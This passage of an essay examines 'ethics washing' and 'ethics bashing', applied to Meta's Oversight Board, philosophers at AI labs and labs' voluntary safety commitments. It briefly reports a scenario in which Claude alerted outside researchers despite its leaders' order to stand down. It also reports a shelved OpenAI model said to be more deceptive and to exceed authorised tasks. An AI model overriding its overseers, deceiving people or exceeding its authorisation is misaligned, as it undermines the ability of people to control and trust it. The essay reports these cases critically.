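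Some recommendations had measurable effects. After the Board persuaded Meta to allow a slogan that can be translated as "death to" or "down with" Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, the number of Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same accounts, pages and groups. Meta also began telling users which rule they had supposedly broken.

The Oversight Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a nearly identical share, 74% of 317, which includes recommendations still in progress and things Meta says it already does. Meta's appendix on the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations, of which the company had completed 21. The appendix leaves out most of the older recommendations, so this is not an overall rate, but it suggests that Meta has completed less than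 75% of the total.

Board members have also kept criticizing Meta, which people hired only to make the company look good would not do. In September 2026 they overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). A month later they called for more transparent and consistent enforcement around elections, after mistakes involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026).

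The prediction about regulation has not held up well. In 2022 the EU passed the Digital Services Act, which places legal duties on large platforms, including some about how they recommend content. The United States has no similar law, but the First Amendment could be the reason, rather than the Board. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) does fit Bietti's suspicion, because it highlights a Board paper on protecting free expression in EU technology regulation. The Board is therefore taking part in debates about the laws that bind Meta, although it may have good reasons for its views.

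Bietti was more accurate about the narrowing of debate. The achievements the Board highlights mostly concern what Meta removes, labels or explains to users, rather than what its feed promotes. Turner (2026) notes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the Board first reviewed Meta's approach to disabling whole accounts in a case it took up in the second half of 2025. The Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

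None of this shows whether the Board has made the public more accepting of Meta, which is the subject of the first premise. Bietti offers little evidence for that premise, and some of her own cases are evidence against it. Google attracted more scrutiny by appointing an ethics council and hiring Gebru than it would have by doing neither. Once a company has promised to be ethical, its employees and critics can use that promise to criticize its conduct.

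### Exceptions and the remedy

Bietti states her conclusion in two conflicting ways. Early in the 2021 article she says that ethics is "antithetic" to what happens in corporate settings, which suggests that company ethics can't succeed. After the three arguments she writes that there are "no doubt exceptions", companies that really try to do internal ethics work that is independent and useful to society. She names none, though she mentions that Axon's ethics board recognized the need for public oversight of facial recognition.

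Her arguments support only the milder statement. They depend on what companies usually do with their control, and a company could give up some of that control. For example, it could let its ethicists publish without permission or guarantee their funding for ten years. Bietti's reasons for distrusting company ethics can therefore also serve as a checklist for any particular program.

Bietti wants to move most ethics work out of companies. She argues that philosophers and ethics boards should have a mandate that reaches beyond any one company, and that companies should not be their only or main source of money. Anyone who pays for philosophical work on technology should disclose it. She wants this independent work alongside effective laws and outside checks. She does not say who would pay for independent ethics work or appoint the people who do it. Public money does not guarantee independence,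 as the European Commission's industry-heavy expert group showed.

The Oversight Board would fail Bietti's test because Meta funds its trust. But the board's experience also points to a difficulty with her remedy. If a board that Meta created can't get the access it wants, a body with no connection to Meta would probably get less, unless a law obliged the company to open its records. Independent ethics work therefore depends on the legal half of her proposal, at least where a company holds the relevant facts.

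### Van Maanen's objection

Gijs van Maanen's *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022) replies directly to Bietti's 2020 paper. He agrees that we should not confuse ethics with what companies do in its name, but he asks why ethics has offered so little resistance if it is so valuable. He suspects that the usual way of doing ethics, settling on general principles and then applying them, is partly at fault. A company can easily adopt a list of principles. Van Maanen thinks academics who produce such lists share responsibility for their misuse, just as engineers do for the misuse of their products.

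His alternative draws on casuistry, an old method of moral reasoning that compares a case with similar ones instead of deriving the answer from a theory. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who revived interest in it, had served on a US commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds but usually agreed about what to do in specific cases. They began to disagree when they turned to the principles behind their answers.

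Van Maanen combines this with the philosopher Raymond Geuss's questions about who does what to whom, for whose benefit, when to act, and what makes the present arrangement seem legitimate. He adds his own question about whom to involve in answering them. A researcher applying these questions to facial recognition would go to the police departments that buy it and the people they use it on before anyone drafted a principle of fairness. Van Maanen also recommends stories of people who have challenged technology companies, such as the Google employees who walked out in 2018. He would call all this politics rather than ethics, partly because he thinks companies would find the word "politics" harder to use in their publicity.

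Bietti can accept much of this. She too thinks that lists of principles are a poor guide, and she wants philosophers to study the context and ask who pays them. In reflective equilibrium, a firm judgment about a case can overturn a principle, so principles don't come first there either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even describes a possible version without principles, in which people only make their judgments consistent with each other.

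However, Bietti's treatment of specific cases is less contextual than her theory. She spends only a few sentences each on Gebru and IBM, using them to illustrate general claims about companies. Someone following van Maanen would have started with the disputed facts, and might have noticed that Google's reason for dismissing Mitchell differed from the one Bietti gives.

Studying cases might not make ethics harder to misuse. The mathematician Blaise Pascal attacked seventeenth-century casuists for moving further from their moral beliefs with each new case, and a company could likewise find special circumstances to excuse whatever it wanted to do. Van Maanen also says he did not study funding and lobbying in depth as causes of ethics washing. If those are the main causes, changing the method will achieve little without the independence Bietti asks for, because a company can pay for a flattering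 case study as easily as for a list of principles.

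## The argument applied to AI labs' philosophers and safety commitments

Few writers have taken up the term "ethics bashing", and they use it differently. In their 2023 chapter *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, Frank and Klincewicz quote Bietti's definition and set out to combat the backlash it describes, along with cynicism about AI ethics in universities and public policy. They propose being stricter about what AI ethics covers. For example, if it is wrong to predict who will commit another crime, the fault may lie in the practice, and the same objection would apply whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a Magic 8 Ball. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, adopt Bietti's definition of ethics as aspirational inquiry aimed at a better world. But they use "ethics bashing" for a whole wave of criticism of company ethics, including criticism they think is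 fair. Bietti uses the term for a mistake, so fair criticism of an ethics board doesn't count. Recent studies of AI labs cite her only on ethics washing. Nobody seems to have applied "ethics bashing" to the labs' critics, so applying it to them means extending her argument to people she has not discussed.

### Philosophers inside the labs

In *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), Daily Nous lists four philosophers at Anthropic (Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion) and five at Google DeepMind, and notes that DeepMind probably has others. In July the site added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character" while continuing to teach at New York University.

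Their jobs vary. Askell leads the team responsible for Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the AI model to behave. The political philosopher Iason Gabriel has worked at DeepMind since 2017 and was for a time the only philosopher at a leading AI lab, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. His job was to anticipate the ethical consequences of what his colleagues were building. IBTimes UK's *Is Big Tech Teaching Machines To Be Conscious?* reports that DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin to investigate whether machines could be conscious. In a comment on the Daily Nous list, Samuel Elgin describes the humbler work of giving a model a moral dilemma, pressing on the weak points in its argument, and writing up for the firm how well it reasoned.

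OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of "hundreds of moral philosophers" who helped with the rules for ChatGPT. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports him as saying that OpenAI employed them. In a 2026 essay in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read*, the writer H. Mustafa Akyol says that OpenAI consulted them, which could mean as little as exchanging one email with each.

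Bietti counted hiring philosophers with little power over company policy as ethics washing, so whether her criticism applies to AI labs depends partly on what their philosophers can change. Oisín Keohane, who teaches philosophy at Dundee, where Askell once studied, thinks they can change how a model behaves. In the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), he explains that Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles, and that the company trained Claude to criticize and revise its own answers against them. In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and her co-authors address the model directly and give reasons for the principles.

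They are betting that a model which understands the reason for a rule will handle unforeseen cases better. In their example, a model is told always to offer users in distress the same list of support services. It will offer the list even when those services are useless to the person. It may also infer that it is supposed to be the kind of agent that follows a procedure instead of attending to the person it is talking to.

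Google's 2019 council had no such route into a product. Keohane admits that Anthropic has not disclosed how much the constitution changes Claude's behavior, or how reliably. He also agrees with Aziz Huq, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Chicago, that the word "constitution" suggests public accountability that the document lacks. No court enforces it, and Anthropic can revise it.

Askell therefore seems to have more influence than the powerless philosophers Bietti described, but her influence is over the model. Helping to decide how Claude treats a distressed user is different from helping to decide whether Anthropic should build a more powerful Claude. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Lisa Herzog and her co-authors in Daily Nous, describes ethics washing as a process in which the ethicists' conclusions will not significantly affect whether a technology or policy goes ahead.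 That seems too harsh as the only test, because Askell's team could greatly improve Claude's behavior and still be engaged in ethics washing. An engineer who fits better brakes makes a car safer, even with no say in whether it goes on sale. The company would be misleading people only if it presented the brakes as proof that it should be selling the car.

### Critics of the hiring

Mich Ciurria, a philosopher who works on disability, takes the harshest view of these jobs. In Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, Ciurria describes the history of professional philosophy as largely one of "sell-outs" who used their skill in argument to defend the rich and powerful. Ciurria argues that AI companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects but refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits, and that ethicists who point out major risks lose their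 jobs, as Timnit Gebru did at Google. Ciurria would rather see people resist through sabotage, like the workers who once burned factories.

Ciurria objects on moral grounds, so this is mostly not ethics bashing, though it sounds like it. Ciurria complains that rich backers have drowned out the work of "queer, decolonial, and crip ethicists" and calls working for the labs "an abuse of philosophical expertise", which makes sense only if that expertise has a proper use. Other philosophers also distrust the industry's money. Crary (2026), for instance, warned in a talk that philanthropy, particularly from big AI companies, can be mere reputation laundering.

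Ciurria comes closer to what Bietti criticizes by calling it "ridiculous" to assume that these companies have a legitimate interest in ethics. Bietti allowed for exceptions and gave reasons for thinking them rare. Ciurria relies on a general theory of capitalism, which makes it hard to say what a lab could do to count as an exception. Ignoring its philosophers would confirm the theory, but so would taking their advice, which would count as laundering its reputation. Edward Harcourt, writing for the University of Oxford (2026), rejects a similar story in which producers are greedy and consumers are innocent. He points out that people had already made workers smile on demand before anyone built chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved.

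Ciurria's best example is about Claude. Ciurria reports that, in a research scenario, Claude discovered a security risk and alerted outside researchers even though the company's leaders had ordered it to stand down. The lead researchers said that Claude may have acted ethically but should not be able to override human decisions. Ciurria replies that "human" here really means "corporate".

One reason for the researchers' view has nothing to do with profit. A model that overrides people when it is right may also override them when it is wrong. This supports human control, but it does not show that a company's executives should be the ones in control. A philosopher at a lab ought to be able to say so publicly, and it would be a good sign if one did.

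Akyol has the narrower worry that as companies turn responsible AI into audits, checklists and risk registers, their philosophers will spend their days working out how to meet the requirements and stop asking who chose them. In his terms, they would go from being "thinkers", who ask whether a framework is justified, to "hinkers", who help implement it more efficiently. He calls this a risk assessment rather than a description of what anyone at a lab is doing, because nobody outside the teams can see that. He criticizes company ethics but wants more philosophy, and he also defends laws and safety standards.

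One popular remedy is for philosophers to hold university and lab posts at once, keeping the right to publish and dissent. Luciano Floridi, whom Google had picked for its council, proposes this, and Lederman's arrangement looks a little like it. Akyol answers that the daily work can change how people think, whoever employs them. If so, the independent funding that Bietti wants would not be enough either. An independent philosopher who spent ten years filling in risk registers might lose the habit of questioning them.

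Yet constitution writing doesn't fit neatly on either side of Akyol's distinction. The writers have to decide what the framework should contain, and in the 2026 version they also had to explain why. This gives them more occasion than a checklist would to ask whether a principle is justified, but less occasion to ask whether Anthropic should be the one writing the framework.

In late March 2026, about 15 religious thinkers met Anthropic's staff to help refine the constitution, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who took part, said it was not ethics washing because the company seemed sincere. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz wondered whether it makes more sense to ask if what such companies do is ethical, "whatever their true intentions", while watching the incentives in their business model.

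Véliz was talking about the religious meetings, but the advice applies equally well to the hiring of philosophers. It also fits Bietti's definition of ethics washing, which does not require bad motives. Green's account shows why sincerity is little evidence that anything will change. He said everybody in his session wanted to listen, but it was unclear what would come of what they had heard.

None of these four writers dismisses ethics. Ciurria comes closest, but only by deciding in advance what a company's interest in ethics must be. The other three leave room for evidence about what the labs do, and the labs' safety promises provide some of that evidence.

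### Promises about safety

Labs now word many of their promises in terms of safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. The articles from 2024 used "safe" and "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. The article that used "ethics" most announced Scott Schools's appointment as chief compliance officer, and the word came up because he had been Uber's chief ethics and compliance officer.

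Counting words can't measure how much moral thinking goes on at OpenAI. Someone who asks whether a model could help a terrorist is asking a moral question, whatever they call it. The researchers also found "ethics" or a related word in 31 of 180 OpenAI publications, a much higher share than on the website. But because the vocabulary has changed, anyone looking for ethics washing today has to look at safety policies as well as ethics boards.

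Bietti's three arguments against company ethics suggest three questions about a lab's voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires it to keep. Did the commitment make the lab do something it would not otherwise have done? Could people use it to challenge the lab's aims, or only its methods? Did it take the place of a law?

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is good evidence on the first point. Keohane recounts that the company refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, and Anthropic sued. A company that wanted only to look ethical would probably have found a way that did less harm to its business. This counts against Ciurria's expectation that companies will give up nothing that affects their profits.

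The case is also awkward for critics who see law as the public's protection against companies, since here the company was refusing a demand from the state. But Keohane notes that nothing external obliges Anthropic to keep refusing next year. Americans who object to mass surveillance would be safer with a statute against it than with one supplier's refusal, because another supplier could agree to provide what the first refused.

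OpenAI also made a costly decision in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. An internal standard seems to have stopped a product in this case, which Google's council never had the chance to do.

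It is less clear how much credit the standard deserves. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this one back. A better test of the standard would be a model that was safe enough to sell well but still failed it. The safety tests were also about whether this model was fit for release, and a different one, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. They gave nobody a way to ask whether OpenAI should be building ever stronger models. That may be reasonable for a safety test, but it means someone else has to raise the question.

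### Promises under competition

A lab can also change its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the safeguards it uses to how dangerous its models could be. A revision can make a policy better or worse, but the general trend has not been encouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. The institute ranked Anthropic first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. Governments had nothing durable to replace these voluntary commitments when companies began to weaken them.

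Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, offers an explanation that does not require anyone to be insincere. The paper compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and describes "ethics suppression", in which a company keeps its ethics reviewers but they lose influence over its decisions. Faster releases leave the reviewers less time, and they may have no power to escalate an objection. When legal, policy, security and product teams all share responsibility, it is also unclear who has to listen to them. Ethics washing is a gap between a company's image and its practice, whereas ethics suppression can happen to a program that its founders meant seriously.

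Frimpong worked from company documents, public statements and reports, which are better evidence of what happened than of why. The study can't show how much of the decline came from competition and how much from other causes, such as a new chief executive with different priorities. But competition is a plausible explanation. A lab with better people could fix insincerity on its own, but if the problem is competition, the labs need rules that apply to all of them, because a lab that keeps an expensive promise may lose business to one that never made it.

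The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is one attempt at common rules, but it is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

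The accord improves on a single lab's policy because rivals have made the same promises at the same time and there will be some outside checking. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may be choosing auditors before anyone has settled what the audits will test. Bietti would also ask who pays the auditors, who can dismiss them and what they may publish. An auditor that can report only to the company that hired it is in much the same position as an in-house ethicist.

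Whether the accord displaces law is harder to judge. It could prepare for a statute by showing which checks are practical, as the European Commission's ethics guidelines did for its later legislation. It could equally give politicians something to cite when people ask why there is no statute. The promises are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the accord's wording which is happening.

### A company that asks for law

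Critics have usually accused companies of using ethics to avoid regulation, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked to be regulated. In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposes laws that would require leading labs to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

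Neither Metzinger's definition of ethics washing nor Bietti's covers a request for binding law. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had a different objection to the plan, which he called "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

That charge deserves an answer, because companies do write laws for their own benefit, as Amazon did in Virginia. Large labs can also afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. Even the waiting period might help the leading lab if it applied to everyone, since rivals would also have to wait, making it harder for them to catch up.

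Other parts of the plan look less convenient for Anthropic. The government could block its training too, and the officials given that power had recently labeled the company a security risk. That would be a big risk for a business seeking only protection from competitors.

Sacks's phrase is not ethics bashing, since the complaint that a law would serve companies instead of the public is a moral one. But rejecting the plan just because Anthropic might gain from it would resemble the mistake Bietti finds in ethics bashers. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still protect everyone else. To find out whether this plan does, one would have to check which labs its provisions cover, what they would cost a small company, and whether someone with no stake in Anthropic would want them.

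Amodei's plan does leave out the large question of whether labs should build stronger AI at all. He opposes a general pause, so his proposed laws would only govern how they build it. Bietti criticizes in-house ethics for the same kind of omission. But an ethics board may be unable to consider what its company has ruled out, while legislators who receive Amodei's proposal can still hold hearings on a pause.
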